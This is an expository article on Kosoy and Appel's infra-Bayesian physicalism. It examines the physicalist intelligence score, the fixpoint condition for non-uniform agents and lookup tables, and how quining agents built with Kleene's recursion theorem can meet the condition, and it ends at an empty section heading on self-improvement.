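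Kosoy and Appel use a limit of this kind to explain why AIXI is no substitute for a physicalist agent. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, but a highly intelligent agent with this prior would need a lot of data to learn physicalism. To describe a physicalist's expectations from behind a boundary, a hypothesis would have to include the agent's source code. Kosoy and Appel state that an agent's intelligence relative to AIXI's prior can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity, so a highly intelligent agent has long code and gives this hypothesis little weight. A physicalist would likewise need a lot of data to learn that it has a boundary. They add that the problem may take a different form under priors that limit computing resources, where an intelligent agent need not be complex.

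Every program has a finite length, so its score is finite when ξ is a simplicity prior. Kosoy and Appel state that g = ∞ is impossible but don't give this argument.

The result depends on the choice of ξ. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 in each round of an endless game, and ξ fills in the policy table by tossing a fair coin for every history. Choosing 0 adds 1/2 to the loss in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, while choosing 1 adds nothing. A program that always chooses 1 has zero loss. A random policy does as well only if it chooses 1 in every round, which has probability zero, so this trivial program scores infinity.

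### An infinite score and a perfect policy

A program can be optimal without scoring infinity. The best program for the coin game scores 6.3 bits, and no policy has a lower expected loss. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* doesn't derive the relation between an infinite score and exact optimality, but it follows from the paper's definition of the score.

Let B(c) be the set of policies with the lowest possible loss for code c. If p(c) belongs to this set, the policies that do at least as well are exactly the members of B(c), so

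g(c) = −log₂ ξ(B(c)).

An optimal code therefore scores infinity only if ξ gives the best policies a total weight of zero. This is because the "≤" in the definition of g also counts policies that are equally good. If only strictly better policies counted, every optimal agent would score infinity, including c₂ beside the lamp, where all policies are equally good.

Conversely, an infinite score doesn't always mean that the agent is optimal. In an endless game with a button, suppose that never pressing it gives a loss of 0, pressing it exactly once gives 0.5, and pressing it more often gives 1. Let ξ again fill in the policy table with fair coin tosses. A program that presses the button exactly once has a loss of 0.5. A random policy does at least as well with probability zero, since it would have to press the button at most once in infinitely many rounds. The program therefore scores infinity,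 even though never pressing the button would have given a lower loss.

The loss in this game jumps suddenly. A policy could behave exactly like the best one for a million rounds and still have a loss of 1. This problem disappears if the loss is continuous in π, which means that for any policy π and any margin, there is a finite set of histories such that every policy agreeing with π on that set has a loss within that margin of π's loss.

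The baseline mixture must also give positive weight to every open set of policies. Equivalently, for any finite table that assigns actions to histories, a policy drawn at random from the mixture must have a positive probability of agreeing with the table.

Under these two conditions, an infinite score does imply optimality. If p(c) were not optimal, some other policy would have a lower loss. By continuity, there would be a finite table such that every policy agreeing with that better policy on the table also had a lower loss than p(c). A randomly drawn policy would have a positive probability of agreeing with the better policy on the table, so g(c) would be finite.

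A simplicity prior meets the condition on ξ, because a program can contain any finite table and give some fixed action on all other histories. It also gives weight only to computable policies. So with a simplicity prior and a continuous loss, g(c) is infinite exactly when p(c) is optimal and no computable policy is optimal. An infinite score therefore requires more than the fixpoint condition, which requires only that p(c) belong to B(c). So the proof that programs have finite scores leaves open whether a program can meet the fixpoint condition.

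These conclusions matter mainly for endless games. The 2021 formalism has a finite time horizon and finitely many actions and observations, so it has finitely many policies. Every code therefore has at least one best policy, and no agent can score infinity if ξ gives every policy some weight. Kosoy and Appel had not yet worked out the endless version, so had not shown that its loss would be continuous.

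### Agents without a program

The limit on code length does not apply to AIXI because AIXI has no program. The score in *Universal Intelligence* still applies to it, since V(μ, π) requires only a policy.

The physicalist score also requires a code, which must be among the programs that Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe. An uncomputable agent has no code, so the supposition that c follows π does not refer to anything, and g is undefined.

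An uncomputable policy can still have a loss, since one can ask what would happen if a program c behaved like AIXI. But c's score depends on what c actually does, and no program carries out AIXI's policy.

With a simplicity prior for ξ, then, an agent with a program gets a finite score, and an agent without one gets no score. Kosoy and Appel expected that programs could still reach arbitrarily high finite scores. To cover a perfect agent, they suggested extending the definition to non-uniform agents, whose specification can include unlimited extra data. Such an agent might carry out a policy that no program can compute, and the hypotheses could still refer to its specification. But the loss would then also depend on the extra data, which creates the fixpoint problem for these agents.

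## Non-uniform agents and the exact fixpoint condition

The word "non-uniform" comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources a computation needs. There it describes computations that use data no program has to supply.

### Computation with extra data

An ordinary program is uniform because the same finite text handles inputs of every length. For example, a program that tests whether a number is prime can work on both three-digit and million-digit numbers. Non-uniform computation can use a different algorithm for each input length, and it doesn't require anyone to give a general rule for producing them.

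The usual model is the Boolean circuit, a diagram in which AND, OR and NOT gates turn a fixed number of input bits into an output. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a yes-or-no question about strings of any length needs an infinite list of circuits, one for each length, called a circuit family. Arora and Barak (2007) point out in *Computational Complexity* that every such question has a family that answers it correctly. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, so the circuit for that length can store all 2ⁿ answers and look up the right one.

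Circuit families can answer some questions that no program can. In one example from Arora and Barak, each circuit needs only a single built-in bit. If all programs are numbered, no program can correctly determine, for every n, whether program n outputs 1 when its input is a string of n ones. But if a string of n ones stands for the question about program n, there is only one question of each length, so the circuit for length n has only one answer to store. The definition of a circuit family requires only that the right bit exist, whether or not anyone can find it.

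We can also describe non-uniform computation as a finite program that receives, along with each input of length n, an advice string αₙ. Bun (2023), in *Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation*, stresses that the same advice has to work for every input of that length, so it can't just be the answer to the input at hand. Bun, like Arora and Barak, proves that advice and circuits are equally powerful when circuit size, advice length and the program's running time are all at most polynomial in n. For example, we can turn circuits into advice by letting αₙ be a description of the circuit for length n. If a program that uses very little memory must be able to print all the circuits, the family can answer only questions that an ordinary program could answer in a similar time.

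An agent's input is a history, so the advice for the second round of the coin game could be nine guesses, one for each history. Even a short program can store nine guesses without advice. Advice matters in endless games, where it could be an infinite list of AIXI's actions.

### What a non-uniform agent could be

Kosoy and Appel don't define a non-uniform agent. Complexity theory suggests at least three definitions, which differ in whether the extra data count as part of the agent's code.

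The agent could be a lookup table that contains only an action for every history. Every policy then has exactly one code, because two tables that differ in any entry also differ in policy. Changing the agent's action at even one history changes its code, which may change its loss. Most policies can't be represented by anything much smaller than the table. Arora and Barak show by counting circuits that, once n is at least 100, almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs a circuit of size at least 2ⁿ/(10n).

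Alternatively, the agent could be a finite program with an infinite advice string, where both count as code. A lookup table is a special case where the program only copies entries from the advice. But the program can also ignore part of the string or calculate its actions, so one policy can have many codes.

The agent could also be a finite program that consults an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step, such as whether a given program ever stops. If every agent uses the same oracle, the oracle is part of the machine. The agent's code is then only the program, and rewriting the program doesn't change the oracle.

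Each definition would need some change to Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses, which assign outputs to a finite list of programs. In 2021 they had extended parts of the mathematics to countably infinite lists. Programs that consult an oracle fit on such a list because each is a finite text. But by Cantor's argument, there are uncountably many infinite tables and infinite advice strings, so L(c, π) would not yet have a value for every agent of those kinds. One could add an agent's code to the list only when scoring that agent, but then different agents would have different priors.

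Kosoy and Appel present the fixpoint problem as a consequence of admitting non-uniform agents, so their remark makes most sense if the extra data are part of the code. With a shared oracle, only the finite program varies. The loss still depends on that program, but ordinary programs face the same circularity.

### The exact condition

For a code c, the set B(c) contains the policies with the lowest loss while c stays fixed. The fixpoint condition is

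p(c) ∈ B(c),

or, in the form that Kosoy and Appel use,

L(c, p(c)) = min_π L(c, π).

The code c determines the loss on both sides of the condition. It also determines the behaviour on the left, while the minimum on the right runs over every policy, including those that c doesn't carry out. The condition therefore compares a code's behaviour with other behaviour under the same loss, rather than comparing one code with another.

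The fixpoint condition concerns only a code's behaviour, not its text. Suppose a programmer takes a short program, finds a best policy for it, and writes that policy out as a table. If the short program already carried out that policy, it meets the condition, even though the table is a different text.

The condition also requires that a best policy exist. Suppose that in an endless game, first pressing a button in round n gives a loss of 1/n, and never pressing it gives a loss of 1. Any policy that presses the button could do better by waiting one more round, so B(c) is empty and no code can meet the condition. One can then ask only for an ε-solution, a code whose loss is within ε of the limit of these losses, which is 0 here.

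### Why extra data don't break the circle

An agent with unlimited data could store any policy, but storing the best one is difficult because the stored data are part of the agent's code, and the code determines which policy is best.

Suppose an agent has two possible histories and two actions, 0 and 1. There are four lookup tables, which can be written 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the same labels can stand for their policies. Here are the best policies under two different loss functions:

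| Table | Best policy under loss A | Best policy under loss B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 00 | 00 |

Under loss A, a programmer who starts with 00 finds that 01 would be better and writes that table instead. But the best policy for an agent whose code is 01 is 11, for 11 it is 10, and for 10 it is 00, where the programmer began, so no table meets the fixpoint condition. Under loss B, the programmer stops at 11, because the best policy for an agent whose code is 11 is 11 itself.

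If the loss ignored the code, every row would have the same best policy, and the programmer could write out that policy and be finished. AIXI's loss ignores its code, so an infinite table of AIXI's actions meets the condition, although no program can produce the table. The fixpoint problem is therefore separate from the fact that ideal policies may be uncomputable.

### The code with the lowest loss

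A perfect agent could also mean the own-loss minimiser, the code c with the lowest value of L(c, p(c)). If there are finitely many codes, an own-loss minimiser always exists, because a finite set of losses has a smallest value. But it may fail the fixpoint condition.

Suppose there are only two codes, with these losses:

| Code | Loss of action 0 | Loss of action 1 | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
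| c₀ | 0.3 | 0.1 | Action 0 |
| c₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | Action 1 |

The own-loss minimiser is c₀, with a loss of 0.3 against 0.5 for c₁. But c₀ fails the fixpoint condition, because action 1 would have a lower loss of 0.1 by c₀'s own losses. The code c₁ meets the condition even though its loss is higher. Rewriting c₀ to take action 1 would not achieve the loss of 0.1, because the rewritten program would be a different code with its own losses, which in this example is c₁.

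Physicalist intelligence is consistent with the fixpoint condition here. If the baseline mixture gives both actions equal weight, c₁ scores 1 bit and c₀ scores 0.

Adding 0.4 to both of c₀'s losses would make c₁ the own-loss minimiser, but it wouldn't change either code's best action or score. Minimising own loss thus makes sense only if the losses of different codes are on a common scale, which the fixpoint condition doesn't require. A common scale is doubtful for selfish agents, because each code's loss measures how things go for that code.

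Machine learning has a close parallel to these two standards. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change the data on which they are judged. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the first one brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data it brings about itself.

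For example, suppose a bank predicts the same probability of default, θ, for all its borrowers. It charges more interest when θ is higher, so the share of borrowers who default is 0.2 + 0.5θ. Let the loss be the squared error of the prediction. If the bank predicts 0.4, then 40% default, and no other prediction would do better for those borrowers, so 0.4 is stable. Its expected loss is 0.24. If the bank predicts 0, only 20% default and the expected loss is 0.20, the lowest possible when each prediction is scored on the defaults it leads to. But this prediction isn't stable, because 0.2 would be more accurate for the same borrowers. A bank that starts at 0 and keeps correcting its prediction to fit the latest data moves to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, and approaches 0.4, where its loss is higher than when it started.

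Stability corresponds to the fixpoint condition, and optimality to the lowest own loss. *Performative Prediction* notes that neither implies the other in general, but they coincide if the data don't depend on the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines approximate stability with a margin ε, much like an ε-solution. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model approximates an optimal one well under certain assumptions. No one has shown that L(c, π) meets comparable assumptions, so this result can't be assumed to hold for physicalist agents.

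The losses also mean different things in the two cases. The bank can collect data under one prediction and check how another would have done on the same data. For a physicalist agent, L(c, π) is usually the loss under the false supposition that c follows π.

### Choosing a program from outside

An earlier theory of agents inside the world uses the own-loss standard. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines the best agent when the environment computes the agent. The agent starts as a string of bits in the environment, which runs it and may alter or destroy it. The value V(c) of an initial program c is the expected utility of everything that follows, with later utility discounted. The best agent is the program with the highest V(c) among all programs of at most l bits. There are finitely many of these, so a best one exists. Orseau and Ring added the length limit because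 the best program might otherwise be infinitely long.

They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside the square can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average, whether or not the square contains a model of itself.

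Orseau and Ring recognise that an embedded agent affects the world merely by calculating the consequences of its actions, so the calculation is about itself. They write that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely" because it calculates a value for every program, outside the agent, and picks the program with the highest value. In their view, only whatever sets the initial program, such as the programmers, genuinely makes a choice.

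This is a good answer for a programmer deciding which program to install. It doesn't cover Kosoy and Appel's question, because V depends only on the program. Without a second argument for the policy, the theory can't express that a program would have done better by behaving differently.

Orseau and Ring also describe an environment that recognises one particular agent and always gives it a reward of 0, while every other agent always gets a reward of 1. They use it to show that no agent can do as well as all others in every environment once the environment contains the agent's code. In terms of L(c, π), the singled-out code has a loss of 1 under every policy, and every other code has a loss of 0. No change of policy would reduce the singled-out code's loss, so it meets the fixpoint condition even though its loss is the highest of all.

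So a code can meet the fixpoint condition and still be a terrible choice for the programmer to run. The own-loss standard has the opposite weakness, since a code can score well on it by luck. In the two-code example, c₀ wins although it takes the worse of its two actions. Kosoy had rejected her simplest measure of 2013 for a similar fault.

Wyeth and Hutter have a different objection to Orseau and Ring's theory. They think it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Their objection seems fair. The theory guarantees that a best program exists but reveals almost nothing about what that program is like. That depends on a distribution over environments, which Orseau and Ring themselves say we know very little about.

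### A loss that no lookup table can satisfy

A loss function with no fixpoint can be very simple. Suppose an agent acts once and has two actions, 0 and 1. There are two lookup tables, each with one entry. Let L(c, π) be 1 if the action of π matches the entry in c, and 0 if it doesn't:

| Entry in the table | Loss of action 0 | Loss of action 1 | What the table does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Action 0 |
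| 1 | 0 | 1 | Action 1 |

The best action for each table is the opposite of its entry. But a lookup table always takes the action in its entry, so neither table meets the fixpoint condition. Both have an own loss of 1, so both are own-loss minimisers, even though each carries out the worst policy by its own loss.

The same construction works for endless games. Number the possible histories h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and let

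L(c, π) = Σ 2^(−i) · [π(hᵢ) = c(hᵢ)].

The square bracket equals 1 if the policy and the table give the same action at history hᵢ, and 0 otherwise. A policy that disagrees with the table at every history has a loss of 0. The policy defined by the table agrees with it at every history, so its loss is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. These losses are the same for every infinite table, including tables that no program can produce.

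Allowing approximate solutions doesn't help, because every table's loss is 1 above the lowest possible loss. There are therefore no ε-solutions for any ε below 1. For ε = 1, every table qualifies, since no loss exceeds 1. Each table also has a physicalist intelligence of 0 bits, because every policy does at least as well as the table's own.

The loss is continuous, but that doesn't prevent the failure either. If two policies agree on the first 20 histories, their losses differ by at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Changing the table only after its twentieth entry changes the loss by at most the same amount.

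No table of fixed actions meets the condition when the loss punishes agreement, because changing the table's policy means changing its entries, which changes the best policy in the same way. A table that held probabilities instead might meet the condition by making both actions equally likely. If the loss rewarded agreement, every table would meet it.

The counterexample also covers programs with advice, as long as they only copy their actions from the advice. A loss of 1 whenever π matches what c actually does would defeat every deterministic code, but finding that loss requires running c or working out what it would do. Kosoy and Appel's loss doesn't require this. For a lookup table the difference hardly matters, because its text shows what it does.

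Losses without a fixpoint are not rare among losses of this general form. Suppose we pick a single best policy at random for each of N lookup tables. The chance that no table's own policy is its best is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 32% for four tables and about 37% for the 59,049 tables of the coin game. If every policy had ten codes instead of one, each with its own randomly chosen best policy, the chance in the coin game would fall to about 1 in 22,000. Losses that come from beliefs about the world aren't random, so these figures don't estimate how likely a physicalist agent is to have a fixpoint. But they suggest that lookup tables are less likely to have one than agents with many codes for each policy.

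### Whether a physicalist agent could have such a loss

The counterexample proves that a loss of the form L(c, π) need not have a fixpoint. It doesn't prove this for the losses that Kosoy and Appel define, which must come from a prior over universes. No one appears to have derived the counterexample from a natural prior in their 2021 formalism.

An artificial prior can produce it, at least in a finite world. Imagine a world that runs every lookup table of a certain size, each in its own box with its first entry printed on the lid. After a table takes its first action, a light in the box turns red if the action matches the printed entry and green if it doesn't. The table then acts again, and the world records this action too, so the table has experienced the colour. The agent is selfish, with a loss of 1 for red and 0 for green. Its only hypothesis describes this world correctly but leaves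 open what each table outputs.

Under the 2021 definitions, a table's loss is 0 if we suppose that it acts against its printed entry and 1 if we suppose that it follows the entry. Every table actually follows its entry and sees red, so no table meets the fixpoint condition.

This hypothesis is strange because it includes the printed entry but treats the table's output as completely unknown, when the two are always the same. A simplicity prior might give such a world some weight, but it would also give weight to many other worlds, and those might determine which policy is best.

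Adding the missing fact to the hypothesis, so that the agent is certain its table follows the entry, makes things worse. When an agent is certain of its own output, supposing the opposite output gives an expected loss of 0, while supposing the actual one gives the ordinary expected loss, which is usually higher. Each table would therefore again seem to do better by acting against its entry, now in almost any world and without any coloured lights.

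Kosoy and Appel would not accept this as a real case of the fixpoint problem, because they require an agent to be uncertain about its own behaviour. But a lookup table can't easily meet that requirement, because few programs have output that is easier to know. If non-uniform agents are lookup tables, the prior has to describe a world in detail without connecting a table's text to what the table does, and Kosoy and Appel don't explain how a natural prior would do that.

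## Programs that read their own text and come close to the optimum

Someone has to choose the actions in a lookup table before the table exists, but a program can calculate its actions when it runs, starting from its own text. It can therefore work out which policy is best for the finished code, so nobody has to guess beforehand.

### How a program obtains its own text

A program that contained a full copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. The way round this is to store a piece of text once and use it twice, as this English instruction does:

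> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quining uses the same trick inside a larger program, which can then measure its own text, search it or calculate a loss from it.

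In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that the trick works in every general-purpose programming language. His second recursion theorem starts from any program P with two inputs, a text and some data. According to the theorem, there is a program c with one input such that, for all data d,

running c on d gives the same result as running P on (c, d).

*Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) describes P as a blueprint. P specifies what to do with a text, and c does it with its own text.

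*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) gives a short version of Kleene's proof. It uses a specialiser S, which takes the text of a two-input program P and a value v, and returns the text of a one-input program with v filled in as the first input. Running S(P, v) on d gives the same result as running P on (v, d). A specialiser is easy to write because it only has to replace the line that reads the first input with one that sets that input to v.

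1. Write a program T that takes a text q and data d, computes S(q, q), and runs P on (S(q, q), d).
2. Let c be S(T, T).

By the definition of S, running c on d is the same as running T on (T, d). T then computes S(T, T), which is c, and runs P on (c, d), as the theorem requires.

Jones carries out this construction in a tiny language with no loops or tests, where a program can obtain its own text in a fixed number of steps. But running that text can be slow. In an earlier experiment he reports, computing n! took exponential time because the interpreter interpreted itself n levels deep.

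The theorem also has a version for several programs, each of which can use the texts of all the others. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) turns the classical proofs into tools that rewrite programs so they can check one another's code.

An agent can use the theorem with a very short blueprint:

```
given a history h:
    c := my own text
    π := a policy that is good by L(c, ·)
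    return the action π(h)
```

The agent finds π by passing the text of c, without running it, to a procedure that calculates losses. This works because L(c, π) can be calculated without knowing what c does.

For example, suppose an agent acts once, choosing 0 or 1, and the better action is 1 if its text has an odd number of characters and 0 if the number is even. The program "print 0" has seven characters, so it fails the fixpoint condition. The program "print 1" also has seven and meets the condition, but only by luck, and adding one space would make it fail. A quining agent counts its own characters and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even, so it meets the condition at any length.

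### An exact solution when the best policy can be computed

The example generalises. Kosoy and Appel don't state the following result, but it takes only a few lines to derive from Kleene's theorem.

Suppose a procedure F accepts any code c, always finishes, and returns the text of a program that gives an action at every history. Suppose also that this program's policy belongs to B(c), the set of best policies for c. Then some program meets the fixpoint condition exactly.

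To prove this, let the blueprint P take a text q and a history h, compute F(q), and run the resulting program on h. By Kleene's theorem, there is a code c that behaves on every history h as P does on (c, h). So c gives the same action as F(c) at every history, which means p(c) = p(F(c)). By assumption, p(F(c)) belongs to B(c), so p(c) does too.

The texts c and F(c) usually differ, and the best policies for them may differ too. A programmer who replaces c with F(c) may therefore find that the loss has changed and have to start again. The quining agent keeps its own text and copies only the behaviour of F(c), so its loss does not change.

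The proof requires only that F be computable. The loss need not be continuous in the code, so the proof holds even if changing one character of c reverses every preference, as in the example.

With a finite horizon, there are finitely many policies, so F can calculate L(c, π) for each one, take the first policy with the lowest loss and write it out as a table. It has to compare the losses exactly, which is possible if they are all fractions. Moser, Frolov and colleagues point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that exact comparison can fail for other computable numbers, because no procedure can always tell whether two of them are equal. An agent with such losses may have to settle for an ε-solution.

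The physicalist loss is a rational number if the prior has finitely many hypotheses, each given by finitely many linear inequalities, and every number in the problem is rational. The test in the bridge transform only adds more linear inequalities, one batch for each rule that assigns a list of outputs to every possible list of outputs. Finding the highest expected loss is then a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve exactly. The problem may be too large to solve in practice, since ten programs have 1,024 possible lists of outputs and therefore 1,024^1,024 rules, a number with 3,083 digits. Kosoy and Appel left open how much computation the bridge transform requires, but this doesn't affect whether a solution exists.

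The prior must also cover the agent's code that Kleene's theorem produces, even though that code has to describe the prior. This is possible because a short rule can describe a long list of programs. If the prior covers all programs of up to a million bits, stating that limit takes only about 20 bits of the agent's code, and the prior covers the agent as long as the rest of its code fits into the remaining space.

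Under these conditions, an ordinary program with a finite horizon can be a perfect agent, meaning that it satisfies the fixpoint condition. The 2021 definitions allow this, although Kosoy and Appel mention the fixpoint problem only for non-uniform agents.

### Why lookup tables are no better off

No lookup table meets the fixpoint condition if the loss penalizes agreement with the table's own entries. Yet the best policy for each table is easy to compute by reversing every entry, so one might expect Kleene's theorem to supply a solution.

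The theorem does supply a program. The program could carry a table in its text, look up the entry for the current history and do the opposite. If the loss for this program also penalizes agreement with the entries, the program meets the condition. But it isn't a lookup table, because it doesn't do what its entries specify. A lookup table has no instructions for reading itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to a language that contains only tables.

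A loss can defeat every table because a table lists its behaviour explicitly, so anyone who can read the entries can name a policy that differs from them. No procedure can do the same for all programs. It would have to take any text and return a program that always acts and always behaves differently from the program in the text, but by the result above, some code behaves exactly like the program returned for it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can even decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

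*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) proves that if every program in a language is certain to answer, and one procedure can run them all, then the language leaves out some computable policies. Suppose the procedure could always compute the answer, 0 or 1, that program number n gives to input m, and suppose these programs covered every computable way of answering all inputs. Another program could then take any n, compute program n's answer to input n, and return the opposite. This program would have to be on the list under some number k, and on input k it would have to disagree with itself. Programs in general escape this contradiction partly because some of them never halt.

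### A loss that punishes what the code actually does

A loss could still depend on a program's behaviour even though no procedure can determine that behaviour from the text. For an agent that chooses once between two actions, let L(c, π) be 1 if π takes the same action as c, and 0 otherwise. Then no program that acts meets the fixpoint condition, because the other action would have had a lower loss.

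Kleene's theorem seems to contradict this. A simple procedure can turn any code c into the program "run c, then do the opposite", and the theorem implies that for some c, the two programs behave exactly the same.

That program obtains its own text and starts to run it. The copy does the same, and so does every later copy, so the program never acts. There is no contradiction, since a program that never answers behaves the same as one that waits for that answer and then reverses it. But a program that never acts has no policy, so it isn't an agent. The exact result above excludes this case by requiring F to return programs that always act.

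With a deadline, an agent that would have looped forever takes the worse action instead. Suppose every agent has a million steps in which to act and takes action 0 if it runs out of time. An outside observer can run any such agent for a million steps to see what it does, so the loss that punishes its actual behaviour is now computable. Still, no agent meets the condition. An agent that tries to run itself to the end and then do the opposite needs more than a million steps, so it takes action 0 by default, when action 1 would have been better.

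Agents with a deadline are therefore in the same position as lookup tables if someone with more time chooses the loss. Kosoy and Appel's loss avoids this as long as the prior leaves the agent's own behaviour uncertain. A prior that included the results of long simulations of the agent would remove that uncertainty.

### Searching for a policy within ε of the best

For an endless game, Kosoy and Appel make a weaker claim than the exact result. They write that once they have worked out an infinite-horizon version of their formalism, "it should be possible to prove" that agents with arbitrarily high finite scores exist. They reason that the agent can use quining to obtain its own text, then search by brute force for a policy whose loss is less than ε above the infimum, the greatest lower bound on the losses of all policies for that text.

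An example shows how the search could work. Let each step have a loss between 0 and 1, and discount later steps by a factor of 0.9. The normalised total loss is

0.1 × (ℓ₁ + 0.9 ℓ₂ + 0.9² ℓ₃ + ...),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Everything after step n contributes at most 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.0108 after 43 steps and 0.0097 after 44, so for ε = 0.01 the agent has to look 44 steps ahead:

1. List every policy for the first 44 steps, and let each continue with some fixed action after that.
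2. Calculate the loss of each policy to within 0.00015.
3. Follow the policy with the lowest calculated loss.

If two policies agree for 44 steps in an ordinary environment, their losses differ by at most 0.0097. The list therefore contains a policy whose loss is within 0.0097 of the infimum. Errors in the calculated losses could lead the agent to choose a slightly worse policy, but they add at most 0.0003, so the chosen policy's loss is less than 0.01 above the infimum.

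The search is finite but extremely long. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent can face about 17.6 trillion different records of observations over the 44 steps, and a policy must specify an action for each. There are therefore about 2 to the power of 17.6 trillion policies, a number with about 5.3 trillion digits. Halving ε adds about seven steps, and each step roughly squares the number of policies.

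The method requires a loss L(c, π) that the agent can calculate to any precision from the text c and a finite description of π. For a given ε, the agent must also be able to work out how far ahead it has to look, which reduces the search to finitely many policies.

Discounting doesn't guarantee the second requirement for a physicalist agent. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent through 100 steps before the game begins, and sets the loss of the first real step according to the hundredth simulated action. The first step can add as much as 0.1 to the total loss, so two policies that agree for 99 steps can differ in loss by 0.1. A search over 44 steps would miss this difference. The agent would have to look as far ahead as every predictor to which its prior gives appreciable weight.

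The first requirement is also harder to meet in infinite worlds, where a good approximation to a hypothesis may give a bad approximation to the loss. Kosoy and Appel found that the bridge transform is continuous when all the sets involved are finite, but can be discontinuous otherwise. For example, suppose a world records 0 if a program outputs 0, and 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n, the output can be determined from the record, so the universe must be running the program. But as n grows, 1/n approaches 0. In the limit the record is 0 for either output, so the output can't be determined from it, and the program may not be running at all. Kosoy and Appel added that a weaker kind of continuity still seemed to hold. In January 2023, Kosoy wrote up a mathematical structure meant to allow infinitely many programs. It restricts the maps between computational universes so that each output depends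 on finitely many inputs, and each input affects finitely many outputs.

The choice of prior matters too. If a prior has infinitely many hypotheses with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent can ignore all but the first 13. The rest have a total weight of about 0.00012, so they can't change a loss between 0 and 1 by more than that. This assumes the agent can calculate the loss under each of the 13.

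AIXI's simplicity prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, doesn't allow such a calculation. Leike and Hutter explain that the prior is attractive because its predictions converge to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. But the agent would have to know which programs eventually produce predictions, and no procedure can determine this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that even ε-optimal policies are undecidable in this setting. The limit computable version of AIXI doesn't help, because a program could never determine when to stop revising its guess and act.

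Kosoy and Appel's open problems include finding a natural counterpart of Solomonoff's prior for physicalist agents. A brute-force search would need a computable substitute, such as a prior that covers only hypotheses with limited running time.

### From a small ε to a high score

Even a successful search doesn't ensure a high physicalist intelligence. If the agent comes within ε of the infimum, so does every policy at least as good. As ε shrinks, the score g therefore grows without limit only if the baseline mixture ξ gives these policies a total weight that shrinks to zero.

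This can fail even in a simple endless game where always choosing 1 is best. A simplicity prior gives that policy a fixed positive weight, and no agent in that game can exceed the corresponding score.

More generally, if the loss is continuous and ξ is a simplicity prior, the weight for a given code shrinks to zero only when no computable policy is best for that code. The procedure F in the exact result requires a computable best policy for every code. So where F exists, every code has a limit on its score that better behaviour could not remove. The limits could still differ between codes, and there might be no upper bound on them.

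Because ε is part of the agent's text, an agent with a smaller ε has different code and possibly a different loss. Proving that g is unbounded would therefore require showing that the weight shrinks along the whole sequence of agents, each judged by its own loss.

Kosoy and Appel knew they had not proved the claim. Their list of research directions includes proving that g "is truly unbounded", which they considered one of the more or less formalised problems. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on the framework's open problems, having worked mostly on other parts of infra-Bayesianism.

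An agent can meet the fixpoint condition even if the computation its search requires makes it perform badly. In Soares's box with the thermometer, an agent that ran such a long search would overheat and lose every prize, but it could still meet the condition if running its code produced the same heat under every policy.

### Kosoy's later comments on quining

Kosoy returned to quining in later notes, starting from the fact that a blueprint can have more than one solution, which Jones also mentions. In the example with the odd and even texts, two versions of the same agent that differ by one space take opposite actions, and both meet the fixpoint condition. If the theory is supposed to determine what an agent should do, it can therefore give several answers.

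Kosoy thought it might be an advantage that one blueprint can have several solutions. In some decision problems, an agent of this kind does worse than one that follows causal decision theory, which judges actions only by their effects. She suggested that this may be due to the particular quine, and that another solution of the same blueprint might do as well as the causal agent. She didn't prove this, and it would still leave open how an agent should choose among the solutions.

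Her other comment concerned agents that don't know their own source code, as humans arguably don't. Kosoy answered that a person can use the theory as advice on which procedure to follow, and that procedure can obtain its own text by quining even if the person can't. The theory can also be used to describe agents, in which case only whoever calculates the score needs to know the agent's code. The 2021 list of research directions included uncertainty about the source code, with a later note that quining may make this unnecessary.

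This is a fair answer for the descriptive use. The advice is more doubtful, because the code is now the procedure's, but the outcome depends on the whole person who carries out the procedure.

Kosoy also proposed a criterion for learning in physicalist agents, which she called a candidate for the ultimate standard that an agent should meet. The agent has three parts. A Simulator runs computations as thought experiments, a Learner decides which ones to run, and a Controller deals with the outside world. During training, the Learner uses the Simulator and then writes a program for the Controller, which takes over when training ends. The definition includes the Learner's source code through quining.

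The agent learns about mathematics, meaning what programs output. It can't safely learn everything about the physical world by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. Under the criterion, the agent's regret, roughly how much worse it does than it could have done with another policy, must shrink to zero in the limit. The agent doesn't need to learn anything about programs that never halt.

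The Learner may choose which programs to test at random, because if it followed a fixed rule, a worst-case world could behave differently exactly where it looked. The criterion also ignores the side effects of the Simulator's computations, on the principle that an agent should be judged by its decisions and not by how it reaches them. This helps an agent that needs unlimited experiments, but it leaves out effects such as the heat in Soares's box. Kosoy's criterion requires steady improvement instead of a perfect code, but defining it doesn't prove that any program satisfies it.

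### Self-improvement and the same theorem

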